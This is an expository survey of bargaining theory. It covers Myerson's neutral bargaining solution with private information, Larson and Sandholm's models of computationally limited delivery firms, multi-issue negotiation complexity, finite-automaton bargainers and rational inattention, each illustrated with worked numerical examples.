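Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, had already extended Nash's theory to private information. They modelled the talks as a particular game and considered a class of its equilibria with special stability properties. Axioms then selected one outcome from these equilibria and their probability mixtures. Their solution maximizes a product in which each type's gain has that type's probability as its exponent. For the road, the product is

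A's gain × (high type's gain)^0.9 × (low type's gain)^0.1

In 1979 Myerson kept this product and had an arbitrator maximize it over all incentive compatible rules, so that the answer would not depend on a particular bargaining procedure. The revelation principle allowed him to do this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) lists him among several researchers who independently extended that principle to games with private information.

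At the maximum for the road, each term in the limit of 9 is proportional to its exponent, and the exponents add up to 2. A's gain is therefore 4.50, 0.8 times the high type's gain is 4.05, and 0.2 times the low type's gain is 0.45, so the high type gains about 5.06 and the low type 2.25. The high type always gets the road and pays about 4.94. If B claims to be the low type, they build the road with probability 0.5625, and B pays 1 dollar when they do.

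Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues (1995) object, in *On Arbitration for the Bayesian Collective Choice Problem*, that an arbitrator maximizes its own fairness function and so has no reason to adopt a formula that describes pure bargaining.

The exponents also make the chosen rule depend on notation. A's ranking of the rules depends only on the probability of each type multiplied by A's utility when B is that type. Suppose we change A's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to one half each, and multiply A's utility by 1.8 when B is the high type and by 0.2 when B is the low type. A and B both rank the rules exactly as before. But the exponents are now both one half, and maximizing the product gives gains of 4.50, 5 and 2.50, which moves money from the high type to the low type.

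### Demands that reveal a type

The flat rule, the coin toss and the product rule all give A 4.50. They differ only in how they treat B's two types, of which just one exists. B has a reason to compromise with the other type even though it knows its own, because A draws conclusions from what B asks for.

Among the rules that give A 4.50, the flat rule is best for the high type and the coin toss is best for the low type. If each type demanded its favourite, A would know that anyone who asked for a coin toss was the low type. Against the low type, A gains nothing from a coin toss, because A either pays for the whole road or demands 10 and is refused. A would therefore reject the proposal and ask for, say, 2.50. To avoid revealing its type, the low type has to make a demand that the high type could also have made.

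Myerson's inscrutability principle generalizes this point. Suppose that different types of a party would propose different rules, and that the other side would accept them all. The types could get the same results by all proposing one combined rule, under which the party confidentially reports its type and the rule that type would have proposed then applies. No type has a reason to lie, because each could already have proposed another type's rule and chose not to. One can therefore assume that all types propose the same rule, so the proposal reveals nothing about the party's type. This rule has to balance what the party wants against what it would have wanted as another type.

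*Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* (Salamanca) uses an example with a seller and a buyer to show how such a balance can arise. With probability 2/5, a good is of high quality and is worth 5 to the seller and 10 to the buyer. Otherwise it is of low quality and is worth nothing to the seller and 5 to the buyer. Only the seller knows the quality, and she can dictate the terms as long as the buyer does not expect to lose.

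The seller could ask for a flat 7, the buyer's average value, and gain 2 if the quality is high and 7 if it is low. Or she could announce the quality and charge the buyer his full value, 10 for high quality or 5 for low, with the sale going through only half the time when she announces high quality. This plan earns her 2.50 if the quality is high and 5 if it is low. She gains nothing by lying about a low-quality good, since a 50% chance of selling it for 10 is also worth 5.

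A seller with a low-quality good would prefer the flat price. But if only she asked for it, the buyer would conclude that the good was worth 5 to him and refuse to pay 7. The plan with two prices avoids this problem because the buyer can accept it whatever he infers about the quality. No other incentive compatible plan is better for both types of seller. Myerson called a plan with these two properties a strong solution and argued that both types should demand it. In this example, the compromise favours the seller with a high-quality good.

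### The neutral bargaining solution

Myerson's solution of 1984, the neutral bargaining solution, is the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies three axioms:

- Changes in probabilities and utilities that leave every party's preferences the same do not change the solution (probability invariance).
- If an outcome is a solution when the parties have extra options, and it is still possible and efficient without them, it remains a solution (extension).
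- If each party has a strong solution, and a coin toss between the two is efficient, the coin toss is a solution (random dictatorship).

The third axiom determines the solution to the road problem. B's strong solution is to make A pay for everything, which A can accept whatever it infers about B. A has no private information, and its best demand is 10. A coin toss between these two demands is efficient because it reaches the limit of 9. The coin toss is therefore the neutral solution, and it gives A a gain of 4.50, B's high type 5 and B's low type 2.50.

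When the coin toss is inefficient, the solution depends more on the extension axiom. Salamanca illustrates this with a sale with no private information. The good is worth nothing to the seller and 10 to the buyer, but the seller pays a 60 percent tax on any income above 5. If the seller sets the price, she charges 10 and keeps 7. If the buyer sets it, he pays nothing and gains 10. The coin toss is therefore worth 3.50 to her and 5 to him, while a fixed price of 5 would give each of them 5. If the parties could also trade without the tax, the coin toss would be worth 5 to each. They can achieve the same gains under the tax by trading at 5, so the axiom selects that price.

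Private information complicates this step. Extra options may make it easier to keep the parties honest, and the original outcome may then stop being efficient. Myerson's answer was to let the parties imagine transferring what he called virtual utility. As Myerson (1982), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, explains, a party's virtual utility exaggerates how its preferences differ from those of the types that might want to imitate it. When only one party has private information, type t gets this virtual utility from a decision:

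[(w(t) + m(t))·u(t) − the sum over other types s of m(s, t)·u(s)] / p(t)

Here u(t) is type t's real utility from the decision, p(t) is the type's probability, and w(t) is the weight on its gain. m(s, t) measures how much type s's temptation to pass itself off as t restricts the parties, and m(t) is the sum of m(t, s) over all types s that t could pretend to be.

For the road, the weights are the coefficients 0.8 and 0.2 from the limit of 9. The only temptation that matters is the high type's wish to pass as low. Its number is 0.1, the multiple of the high type's honesty condition used in the proof of the limit. The high type's virtual utility is then (0.8 + 0.1)/0.9 times its real utility, so the two are equal. The low type's virtual utility is (0.2 × its own utility − 0.1 × the high type's utility)/0.1, or twice its own utility minus the high type's. A free road is worth 5 to the low type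 and 10 to the high type, so the low type's virtual utility from it is 2 × 5 − 10 = 0.

Two conditions characterize the solution in such cases. For each type, the parties choose only decisions with the largest total virtual utility, and each party expects half of the virtual surplus. With the high type, the virtual surplus is 10, so A and B get 5 each. With the low type, it is 0 whether or not they build, so the solution can leave the road unbuilt. The low type's virtual gain must also be 0, so twice its real gain equals the high type's gain of 5, and its real gain is 2.50. A gets 5 with probability 0.9, for an expected gain of 4.50.

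| Rule | A | High type | Low type | Chance of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution if A knew B's type | 4.75 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 100% |
| A's final demand | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| B's final demand | 0 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 100% |
| B always pays 4.50 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Largest Nash product | 4.50 | 5.06 | 2.25 | 95.6% |
| Neutral solution (coin toss) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 95% |

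Both types of B gain as much under the neutral solution as they would if A knew B's type. Only A loses because B's type is private, gaining 0.25 less on average.

### Commitment, beliefs and uniqueness

Like the double auction, the coin-toss rule works only if its result is binding. When the low type refuses to pay 10, A learns B's type, and both would then gain if they built the road with B contributing 2.50. If the high type expected A to give in, it would refuse too. Its average gain would rise from 5 to 8.75, because it would gain 10 when it won the toss and 7.50 when it lost. A must therefore be able to stand by its final demand, or a mediator must enforce the outcome.

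The parties also have to know what A believes about B. Salamanca notes that the model formally loses no generality by assuming a common prior, meaning that all beliefs come from one shared set of probabilities, because probability invariance lets one convert differing beliefs into shared ones. But the result can be very sensitive to those beliefs. If A assigns the high type a probability above one half, A's best demand is 10, and B's two types gain 5 and 2.50. Below one half, A's best demand is 5, which both types accept. B then pays 2.50 on average and the high type gains 7.50, so a shift in A's belief from 51 to 49 percent raises the high type's gain by half.

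At exactly one half, A is indifferent between demanding 10 and demanding 5. Salamanca counts a rule as inefficient only if another would make every type strictly better off, so both coin tosses are efficient. In this case, the neutral solution is not unique. The choice matters a good deal to the high type, but the axioms do not determine it.

Under private information, the seemingly simpler fairness standard of equal gains can leave everyone with no gain. By claiming to be low, the high type would gain 5qL more than the low type does, and the low type itself gains at most 5qL. The high type's gain is therefore always at least twice the low type's, so the two can be equal only if both are zero. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, find a similar result when what the parties would get without an agreement is private. If their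 beliefs are independent, a rule of equal gains judged at the interim stage almost always selects disagreement.

Most later criticism concerns Myerson's extension of the solution to three or more parties. Salamanca adds a player C who, like A, values the road at 10. A and C could build it together and gain 5 each whatever B's type, which is more than either could expect from a fair deal with B. Yet Myerson's extension gives A, C and B's high type 3.33 each, and the low type 1.67, as if the risk that B is the low type did not weaken B's position. Salamanca finds this implausible but concedes that others may disagree.

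An example by de Clippel (2005) raises the opposite objection. A seller has a good that is worthless to him, and the only buyer values it at 90 with probability 0.8 and at 30 otherwise. A broker adds nothing to the surplus, but the broker's participation partly frees the seller and the buyer from the constraints that keep the buyer honest. Myerson's extension still gives the broker nothing. Salamanca's own alternative handles his three-player road example better, but in some games it has no solution. These objections do not undermine the two-party solution, and Salamanca's later rule, based on random dictatorship, coincides with it when there are only two parties.

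### The work of finding the rule

A coin toss solves the road problem with almost no calculation, but larger problems need much more. A rule for the road consists of six probabilities, one for each combination of two possible reports and three decisions (build at A's expense, build at B's expense, or do not build), and must satisfy two honesty conditions. With 20 types on each side and 50 possible decisions, a rule has 20,000 probabilities and 760 honesty conditions.

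If the weights on the types' gains are given, finding an efficient rule is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely at this size. Maximising the Nash product is harder because, as *Reduced-Form Allocations with Complementarity* (2022) points out, it is not linear. The neutral solution adds a circular requirement. The weights determine the virtual surplus, and splitting that surplus equally must produce a rule that is efficient under the same weights. Salamanca describes this as a fixed-point problem.

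Checking a proposed answer takes much less work than finding one. If A's computer supplies the rule, its weights, and the numbers that measure temptation, B can verify the honesty conditions and the equal split by arithmetic, without searching for a better rule. This helps only when the list of types is short enough to check. A party whose private information consists of 30 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible types, and even writing out the full rule becomes impractical.

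## Two delivery firms with limited time to compute

Two delivery firms might save money by pooling their parcels and trucks, because one firm's trucks may already pass the other's customers. Before they can divide the savings, at least one of them has to estimate how large they are, which requires good routes for each firm alone and for both together. Route planning of this kind is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The firms may have to use the best routes they can find before the trucks leave.

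Larson and Sandholm modelled this situation as a game in *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000) and developed the model in a longer article, *Bargaining with Limited Computation* (2001). Game theorists had already studied players with limited memory or foresight, and the difficulty of computing a good strategy. In their game, the hard computation is solving the firms' own business problems, and each firm chooses which problem to spend its computing time on.

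### The game

Each firm has an anytime algorithm, a program that can be stopped at any time with a usable solution and improves that solution the longer it runs. At every step a firm can run the program on its own routes, on the other firm's routes, or on the joint plan. Steps are free but limited in number. Neither firm sees what the other is computing, and they do not communicate before the deadline.

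At the deadline, one firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to split the cost of the joint plan in a particular way. If the other firm accepts, they carry out the proposer's version of the plan. If it refuses, each firm uses the routes it has found for operating alone, and the cost of those routes is its fallback.

To decide what to work on, a firm needs a performance profile, which describes how the solution improves with computing time. A deterministic profile gives the exact result in advance. A stochastic profile is a tree in which each branch has a probability, so the firm can revise its forecast as the run proceeds. The firm can build the tree from records of earlier runs, but it may need many of them, since with ten levels of quality and five steps there are up to 100,000 possible paths.

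Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, call their solution concept a deliberation equilibrium. Each firm's strategy includes its computing steps as well as its offers and replies, and neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. In the bargaining game, Larson and Sandholm also require each choice to be the firm's best from that point on, given beliefs about the other firm's computing that are consistent with the equilibrium strategies.

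### Unequal hours

Suppose that firms A and B each pay 100 dollars to run their own routes, and that further computing would not improve those routes. The joint plan costs 190 dollars after one hour of computing and 165 after two. If each firm runs the same program for an hour, both get the same 190-dollar plan, so their separate hours do not produce the 165-dollar plan.

The surplus is 10 dollars with one hour and 35 dollars with two. The firm that makes the offer asks the other to pay 100 dollars, the most the other will accept, and keeps the whole surplus.

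| A's hours | B's hours | Proposer | Cost of the joint plan | Surplus | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 190 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 165 | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | B | 190 | 10 | 100 | 90 |

A's second hour of computing is worth 25 dollars to A if A makes the offer, but it benefits neither firm if B does. When B proposes, A may have computed a better plan, but the rules give the firms no way to use it. Both firms would gain if A could buy the right to make the offer for between 10 and 35 dollars. No bargaining weight could explain why the total is 10 dollars when B proposes and 35 dollars when A does.

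### When the firms know who will make the offer

If B knows that A will make the offer, B's best strategy is to spend all its time on its own routes and accept any offer at least as good as its fallback. Larson and Sandholm prove that this strategy is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever A does, because computing can benefit B only by improving its fallback.

This can be wasteful. Suppose an hour's work would cut the cost of B's own routes from 100 dollars to 90. If B does the work, A can ask B to pay only 90 dollars towards A's 165-dollar plan and has to pay the other 75 itself. The work shifts 10 dollars of the cost from B to A but doesn't reduce the total, because the firms follow A's plan and never use B's new routes.

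If the profiles are deterministic and both firms know the deadline, A spends all its time on either the joint plan or its own routes, whichever leaves it paying less. Suppose B's routes cost 100 dollars again, but an hour's work would now cut the cost of A's own routes from 100 to 85. With one hour, A should improve its own routes, since the joint plan would leave it paying 90. With two hours, A should work on the joint plan, which would leave it paying 65.

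Suppose A does not know the deadline, and the talks end after one hour with probability q and after two hours otherwise. Starting with the joint plan costs A an average of 90q + 65(1 − q) dollars, and starting with its own routes costs it 85 dollars, so the joint plan is the better start if q is below 0.8. After each hour that passes without the talks ending, A updates the probabilities of the remaining possible deadlines.

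With stochastic profiles, A may switch between problems several times. Suppose that A has two hours, and that the first hour of work on the joint plan gives a plan costing either 190 or 205 dollars, with equal probability. A second hour would reduce the 190 to 165, but the 205 only to 200. A should start on the joint plan and continue if the first hour gives 190. If it gives 205, A should switch to its own routes and pay 85, because it would pay 100 if it finished the joint plan. With this strategy A pays 75 dollars on average, compared with 85 if it never tried the joint plan.

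Larson and Sandholm give algorithms that find the proposer's best strategy by working backwards from the deadline. With deterministic profiles and an uncertain deadline, the running time grows with the square of the number of steps. With stochastic profiles it can grow much faster. If each of the three trees branches two ways at every step, the bound on the running time is proportional to about 4,000 for two steps, 134 million for three and 280 trillion for four. A firm can do this calculation before the orders arrive, and the model does not count it against the firm's limited computing time. The equilibrium is a poor guide to how a firm will behave if it cannot do the calculation.

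### Estimating the other firm's fallback

Computing time can also replace some of the information that the other firm would not give honestly. Suppose B's own routes cost either 100 or 80 dollars, with equal probability, and B will know which by the deadline. A's own routes cost 100 dollars. A makes the offer and has two hours to compute, which is enough to find the 165-dollar joint plan.

If A asks B to pay 100 dollars, B agrees only if its own routes would cost that much. A pays 65 when B agrees and 100 when B refuses, and each happens half the time, so A pays 82.50 on average. If A asks for 80, B always agrees and A always pays 85. A therefore asks for 100, and the talks fail half the time, even though the joint plan would have saved the firms 15 dollars in total.

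If A had a third hour and could not improve the joint plan any further, it could spend the hour on B's routing problem, find out what B's routes cost, and ask B to pay exactly that. A would pay 65 or 85 dollars, an average of 75, and the firms would reach every worthwhile agreement. With only two hours, A should not do this, because the joint plan would still cost 190 dollars after one hour of work. A would pay 90 dollars if B's routes cost 100 and could offer no worthwhile agreement if they cost 80, for an average of 95.

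The extra hour is less useful to the two firms together if B's routes are a little more likely to be cheap. If the probability that they cost 80 dollars is 0.6, A's best uninformed demand is 80 dollars, which B always accepts. B then saves 20 dollars when its own routes would have cost 100, for an average saving of 8 dollars. With a third hour, A finds out what to ask, its average cost falls from 85 to 77 dollars, and B's saving disappears. The firms reach no additional agreements, so the hour only moves 8 dollars on average from B to A.

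The estimate may also be wrong. Larson and Sandholm (2002), in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, point out that many routing programs make random choices, so the two firms can get different results from equal work on the same problem. Their model therefore lets a firm explore what the other's program could have found under different random choices. This gives the firm a range of possible fallbacks, but it cannot use the results as routes.

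### When either firm may make the offer

If the firms do not know in advance which of them will make the offer, each has a reason to work on the joint plan, in case it proposes, and on its own routes, in case it has to reply. Larson and Sandholm prove that some games of this kind have no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning no equilibrium in which both firms choose their computing steps without randomizing.

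Suppose, for example, that each delivery firm's own routes cost 130 dollars with no computing and 100 after an hour of computing. Each firm has two hours, and a fair coin tossed at the deadline decides who makes the offer. A firm can spend both hours on the joint plan, which gives it a joint plan costing 165 and a fallback of 130. Or it can spend one hour on the joint plan and one on its own routes, which gives it a joint plan costing 190 and a fallback of 100. The proposer cannot see how the other firm used its time, so its demand depends on what it expects the other firm to have done.

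| Computing choices | Average cost | A change that pays for one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend two hours on the joint plan | 82.50 each | Dividing its hours cuts its cost to 80 |
| Both divide their hours | 95 each | Two hours on the joint plan cut its cost to 82.50 |
| One works on the joint plan, the other divides its hours | 97.50 for the first, 80 for the other | The firm that divides its hours can cut its cost to 67.50 by spending both on the joint plan |

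If both firms are expected to neglect their own routes, each proposer will demand 130 dollars. A firm then does better if it has secretly prepared routes costing 100 dollars, because it can refuse the demand. But if a firm expects the other to ask for only 100 dollars, it doesn't need a better fallback and can put both hours into the joint plan. So for any fixed pair of choices, at least one firm would gain by changing its own.

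The firms are in equilibrium if each chooses between the two ways of computing at random, with equal probabilities. A firm that has found the 165-dollar plan asks the other to pay 100, because it would lose too much if the talks failed. A firm that has found only the 190-dollar plan can fall back on good routes of its own, so it risks asking for 130. Each way costs a firm 90 dollars on average, so neither firm has a reason to prefer one.

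This outcome is inefficient. A quarter of the time, both firms have divided their hours, the proposer asks for 130, and the other refuses, although the joint plan would save 10 dollars. The firms pay a total of 180 dollars on average, but would pay 165 if each could bind itself to spend both hours on the joint plan.

Selfish computing can cause much greater losses in auctions than in the bargaining game. Larson and Sandholm (2002), in *Miscomputing Ratio*, studied auctions in which bidders have to compute what the goods are worth to them, and introduced a measure of the loss that results when each bidder chooses its own computations. Without further assumptions, the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than if someone coordinated the computing. They also found that suitably designed charges for computing can restore the best outcome. Both models are theoretical, so neither shows how much real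 firms lose this way.

### Why early offers do not help

Larson and Sandholm's 2002 model replaces the single offer at the deadline, which may seem unrealistic, with alternating offers. The firms take turns proposing while they compute, and either can accept at any time. In one example, the orders are in by Friday evening and the trucks leave on Monday morning, so the firms have the weekend to compute and negotiate.

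The result is almost the same as before. Apart from special cases in which the programs stop improving early, the firms compute without making offers until the deadline, and then one makes a final offer. If A proposes in the first round, A makes the final offer when the number of rounds is odd, and B makes it when the number is even.

This is because an early offer gives information away. A firm would not knowingly offer terms worse than its own fallback, so B can infer something about the plan and routes A has found from A's offer. B accepts only if the terms are better than it expects to get by waiting, in which case A has offered too much. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) had found a similar effect among bargainers who can make offers at any time. In most of its cases, an agent's payoff did not depend on its discount factor or its attitude to risk.

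Rubinstein's players, by contrast, agree at once because they know the size of the cake and it loses value while they wait. In Larson and Sandholm's model, the plans improve with time and the firms lose nothing by waiting. Firms whose parcels spoil over the weekend would have a reason to settle earlier, but the model leaves out this kind of loss.

The deadlines can also differ. Suppose that A has to start its trucks after two hours, while B can keep working for another hour and cut the cost of its own routes from 100 dollars to 90. The firms must agree by A's deadline. If A makes the offer then, it can ask B for at most 90, even though B has not yet found the cheaper routes. If B makes the offer and has spent its two hours on the joint plan, it can ask A for 100 and pay only 65 itself. The extra hour is worth 10 dollars to B, and the right to propose is worth another 25. Larson and Sandholm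 conclude that the firm with the later deadline does not always have more power. They also find that firms that keep their deadlines private wait until the earlier one and may then fail to agree.

### When computing has a price

A firm may be able to buy as much computing as it wants by renting servers or, in other negotiations, by paying for a language model to reason for longer. Sandholm and Lesser (1997) studied this situation in *Coalitions among Computationally Bounded Agents*. Their agents choose how much computing to buy for each problem, and a group's total cost includes its computing bill. Sandholm and Lesser used routing data from five real dispatch centres to examine which groups would form and hold together, but they did not study how the members would bargain. They also assumed that everyone knows in advance how well the algorithms will perform.

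In the earlier example, each firm's own routes cost 100 dollars without any computing. If an hour of computing costs c dollars, two hours spent on the joint plan bring the firms' total cost to 165 + 2c, compared with 200 if they stay apart. Pooling is therefore worthwhile only if c is below 17.50. At any higher price, spending just one hour does not help either, because the total would be 190 + c, which is more than 200.

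If agents could find the best plan for free, a larger group would never do worse than its members would separately, since it could always use their separate routes. When computing costs money, the group can do worse, because it may spend more on searching for a plan than the plan saves. The cost also affects which firm should compute the plan. If an hour of computing costs A 5 dollars and B 15, the firms gain 25 dollars when A computes the joint plan and only 5 when B does.

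*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2015) accounts for the effort of computing in games more generally. Each player chooses a program to play the game. The player's payoff depends on the result and can be reduced by the programs' running time, memory use or complexity. A player may then rationally decline to work something out when the answer is worth less than the effort.

In such games an equilibrium may not exist. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. In the equilibrium of the ordinary game, each player chooses each move with probability one third. Suppose instead that players have a small amount deducted from their payoff if they use a program that randomizes rather than one that always makes the same move. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and avoids the deduction, so no player will randomize in equilibrium. But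 two fixed moves are not an equilibrium either, because at least one player could switch to a better move.

The delivery firms have the same problem if either has to pay to choose at random. In the equilibrium above, both ways of spending the two hours cost a firm 90 dollars on average, so the firm would save money by picking one without randomizing. Once a firm's choice is predictable, one of the changes in the table would save a firm money. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium exists if randomizing is free and each player has only finitely many programs to choose from. Where neither condition holds, the theory may not predict what computationally limited bargainers will do, even if everyone knows all the costs.

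### Agreements on several issues

Even parties that know what everything is worth may need computing time to work out an offer. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) studies two agents who take turns making offers on how to divide several pies, each of which shrinks every round. The agents value the pies differently. They can negotiate over all the pies as one package, over separate groups at the same time, or over one group after another.

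The package is best because it lets the agents trade one issue against another. In one example with three pies, the agents bargain over the first two together and the third separately. The first mover gets a utility of 3.75 and the other agent gets 0.875. If they bargain over all three as a package, the first mover gets 5.125 and the other still gets 0.875. The first mover now compensates the other with part of the first pie, because this sacrifices the least utility, and keeps all of the other two.

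Finding this offer is easy if both agents know each other's valuations. The proposer first works out how much the other could expect from refusing. It then gives away issues in order, starting with the one where it loses the least for each unit the other gains, until the other would get at least that much. The time needed is proportional to the number of issues times the number of rounds, so 40 issues and 10 rounds require a few hundred simple steps. If the agents are uncertain about each other's utilities, the calculation takes longer, and they may not agree in the first round.

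The problem becomes much harder when an issue has to go entirely to one side, such as a delivery contract that only one firm can hold. *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2007) showed that finding the equilibrium offer is then NP-hard, even with complete information. The proposer can no longer make up a small shortfall with a fraction of the next issue, so it has to find the best combination of whole issues, and there are about a trillion ways to divide forty contracts between two firms.

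An approximate answer takes much less time to compute. Fatima and colleagues give strategies that form an approximate equilibrium and take time proportional to nm/ε², where n is the number of rounds, m the number of issues and ε the relative error. With 10 rounds, 40 issues and an error of 1 percent, this comes to about 4 million, a trivial amount of work for a computer.

The formula also suggests that a proposer with weaker computing bears the resulting loss. The other firm will accept any package that gives it at least as much as it expects from refusing. If the proposer misses the best such package, the proposer gets less, and the other firm may even receive more than it needed. A firm that can only reply has much less to compute, since it only has to add up the value of the package and compare the total with what it expects from refusing. To know what to expect, however, it may have to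 solve the same hard problem for the next round.

These results concern the time needed to calculate an offer. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves lower bounds on how much agents must communicate. The agents, which may be people or AI systems, exchange messages until they approximately agree, with high probability, on every objective in a list. In the worst case, the communication required grows with the number of agents and objectives, and more computing power does not remove the need for it. The bounds apply to agreement on objectives, not to the division of a surplus. Two delivery firms could agree on the cost of every route and still have to decide how to divide the 35-dollar surplus.

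## Offers made by agents with limited memory or attention

The delivery firms had the facts they needed but ran short of time. A bargainer can also have too little memory to keep track of what has happened in the talks, or too little attention to read every offer closely. The main models of memory give little support to the idea that the more limited party gets less, and in one model of attention, a buyer who reads offers imperfectly gains more than one who reads them perfectly.

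### Bargaining machines

Game theorists often model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines what the machine does, and that state and the other player's action together determine the next state. The machine keeps no other record of the past, so the number of states measures its memory. In talks over 100 dollars, a machine that always demands 60 and refuses anything less needs one state. A machine that does this for three rounds and then settles for 40 needs at least four, because it has to count the rounds.

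Rubinstein found a single division in the alternating-offers game by assuming that players work out what they would want to do after every possible sequence of offers. Binmore, Piccione and Samuelson (1998), in *Evolutionary stability in alternating-offers bargaining games*, get close to the same answer without that assumption. They look for strategies that would survive in a large population. Once almost everyone uses such a strategy, no rare alternative does better, and if an alternative does equally well, the simpler of the two has the advantage. They use a weaker measure of complexity than the number of states in the automaton that carries out a strategy.

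Binmore and colleagues find that a surviving strategy leads to immediate agreement, and that neither player would wait one round in order to get the other's share. If both players have discount factor d and player 1 gets a share x, this means

x ≥ d(1 − x) and 1 − x ≥ d·x

so x lies between d/(1 + d) and 1/(1 + d), which are the second and first movers' shares in Rubinstein's formula. For d = 0.9, player 1 gets between 47.4 and 52.6 percent. For d = 0.99, the range shrinks to between 49.75 and 50.25 percent. The result still holds if offers must be in whole cents, a case in which Rubinstein's own requirement can leave several divisions possible.

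The two conditions are easy to explain when the machine has only one state, with one instruction for proposing and another for replying. After a refusal, it acts as if the talks were just starting with the roles reversed. Player 1 could therefore get 1 − x a round later by making an unacceptable offer, and will settle for x now only if that is worth at least as much as 1 − x a round later.

The result suggests that two bargainers with little memory can reach Rubinstein's division without following his reasoning. It does not show whether a simple machine would get more than a more complex one, because the two never bargain with each other in this model. Every machine in the population is under the same pressure to be simple, and simplicity matters only between machines that earn the same payoff.

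Memory matters more when three or more players must all agree. Almost every division is then possible if the players are patient, even when threats must be credible. Suppose three players take turns proposing how to divide 100 dollars, and they expect the first proposer to take only 2 dollars and give the others 49 each. They can hold her to this by promising the whole 100 dollars in the next round to a player who refuses any other offer. Whatever she proposes instead, one of the other two gets at most 50, and that player will refuse if 100 dollars a round later is worth more than 50 now. The same kind of promise deters later proposers from withholding the reward. A machine that plays this way needs four states, one for the original plan and one for each player who might be owed the 100 dollars.

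Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000), in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, assume that each player cares first about its share and prefers a strategy that needs less memory only if the share is the same. This preference limits how long the players can put off an agreement and makes their behavior stationary, meaning that they do the same thing whenever they are in the same position. It does not by itself reduce the range of possible divisions. If the game also has noise, only one division is possible, because players may then actually have to carry out their threats.

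If the three players share a discount factor of 0.9, the surviving division gives the next proposer 0.9 times the current proposer's share, and the player after that 0.81 times that share. The three shares of the 100 dollars are therefore about 36.9, 33.2 and 29.9. They depend on patience and the order of moves, and having more states than the others would not increase anyone's share.

### Unequal machines when talks fail

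A larger memory might still help a party threaten the other with a bad outcome if they don't agree. Suppose that firms A and B are bargaining over 100 dollars a week. Each week until they agree, B chooses one of two markets to sell in, and A chooses one to undercut B in. B earns 40 dollars if they choose different markets and nothing if they choose the same one. For simplicity, A earns nothing in either case.

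If B picks its market by tossing a coin, it earns 20 dollars a week on average, whatever A does. With that as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives B 60 dollars and A 40. If A could predict B's choices, B would earn nothing without an agreement, and Nash's solution would give each firm 50. The ability to predict B's choices would therefore be worth 10 dollars a week to A, even if the firms agreed at once and A never used it.

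A machine cannot randomize during play, but B can choose its machine at random beforehand. With n states, the machine can repeat a cycle of n choices that B has set by n coin tosses. A's machine could predict every later choice after observing one full cycle, but it would need at least 2^n states to record which of the 2^n possible cycles it had seen. That is about a million states for n = 20 and about a trillion for n = 40.

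Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied repeated zero-sum games between finite automata, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He proved that as both automata grow, the average payoff each player can guarantee approaches what it could guarantee in a single round, even if the size of one automaton is a polynomial function of the other's, such as its cube. For a lasting advantage, a player needs an automaton whose size is exponential in the size of the smaller one.

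A machine that large can have an almost complete advantage. Makarov (2020), *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studies a guessing game much like the contest over markets and shows that one machine can defeat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds. The winning machine has 2^n times a polynomial in n states. Makarov estimates that the method Ben-Porath used would need far more, about 10^25 states when n is only 10.

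These results affect bargaining through the payoff each side can secure on its own. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (2000), which studies a restricted player against an unrestricted one, likewise uses the zero-sum case to find these individually rational payoffs. If B's machine is reasonably large, A could have a thousand times as many states and still be unable to push B's fallback much below 20 dollars, so the split would stay close to 60 and 40.

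The theorem protects B only on average over the long run, when the machines are large and B chooses its machine at random. If B always goes to the same market, a machine with a single state can hold B's earnings to zero. The theorem also doesn't cover other ways A might use more memory, such as finding better agreements.

### A buyer who pays for attention

Contracts can be long and products complicated, so a buyer may have to spend time or hire experts to find out what an offer is worth. *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2020) studies a seller who knows the quality v of her good, measured by its value to the buyer, and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at price x. The good costs the seller nothing. The buyer knows how likely each quality is, but learning about the actual quality and price takes attention, which reduces the buyer's payoff.

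If attention were free, the buyer would know both numbers, and the seller would take the whole surplus by asking for exactly v.

Ravid uses a measure of attention due to the economist Christopher Sims, which depends on how much the buyer's decision varies with the offer. Let p be the probability that he accepts a particular offer, and P the average of p over all the offers he expects. Then

attention cost = k·[H(P) − the average of H(p)]

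where H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), and k is the price of attention. H is called entropy and measures uncertainty. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and highest when p is one half. A buyer who accepts everything, or tosses a coin over every offer, pays nothing because he has learned nothing. If half the offers are good and k is 10 dollars, a buyer who accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones pays 3.68 dollars. One who never makes a mistake pays 6.93.

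Under this formula, attention to offers the buyer does not expect is free. He could therefore threaten to notice any unexpected price, and such threats support many equilibria, some of them efficient. Ravid excludes these equilibria by requiring the buyer's response to remain optimal if he assigns a tiny probability to the unexpected offer.

Ravid (2018), in *Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, an earlier working paper that also covers repeated offers, derives the buyer's best response. For a single offer it is

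p/(1 − p) = [P/(1 − P)]·e^((v − x)/k)

The buyer accepts a price equal to the good's quality with the average probability P. Each increase of k in the price divides the odds of acceptance by e, or about 2.7. He therefore often accepts a small overcharge but rarely a large one.

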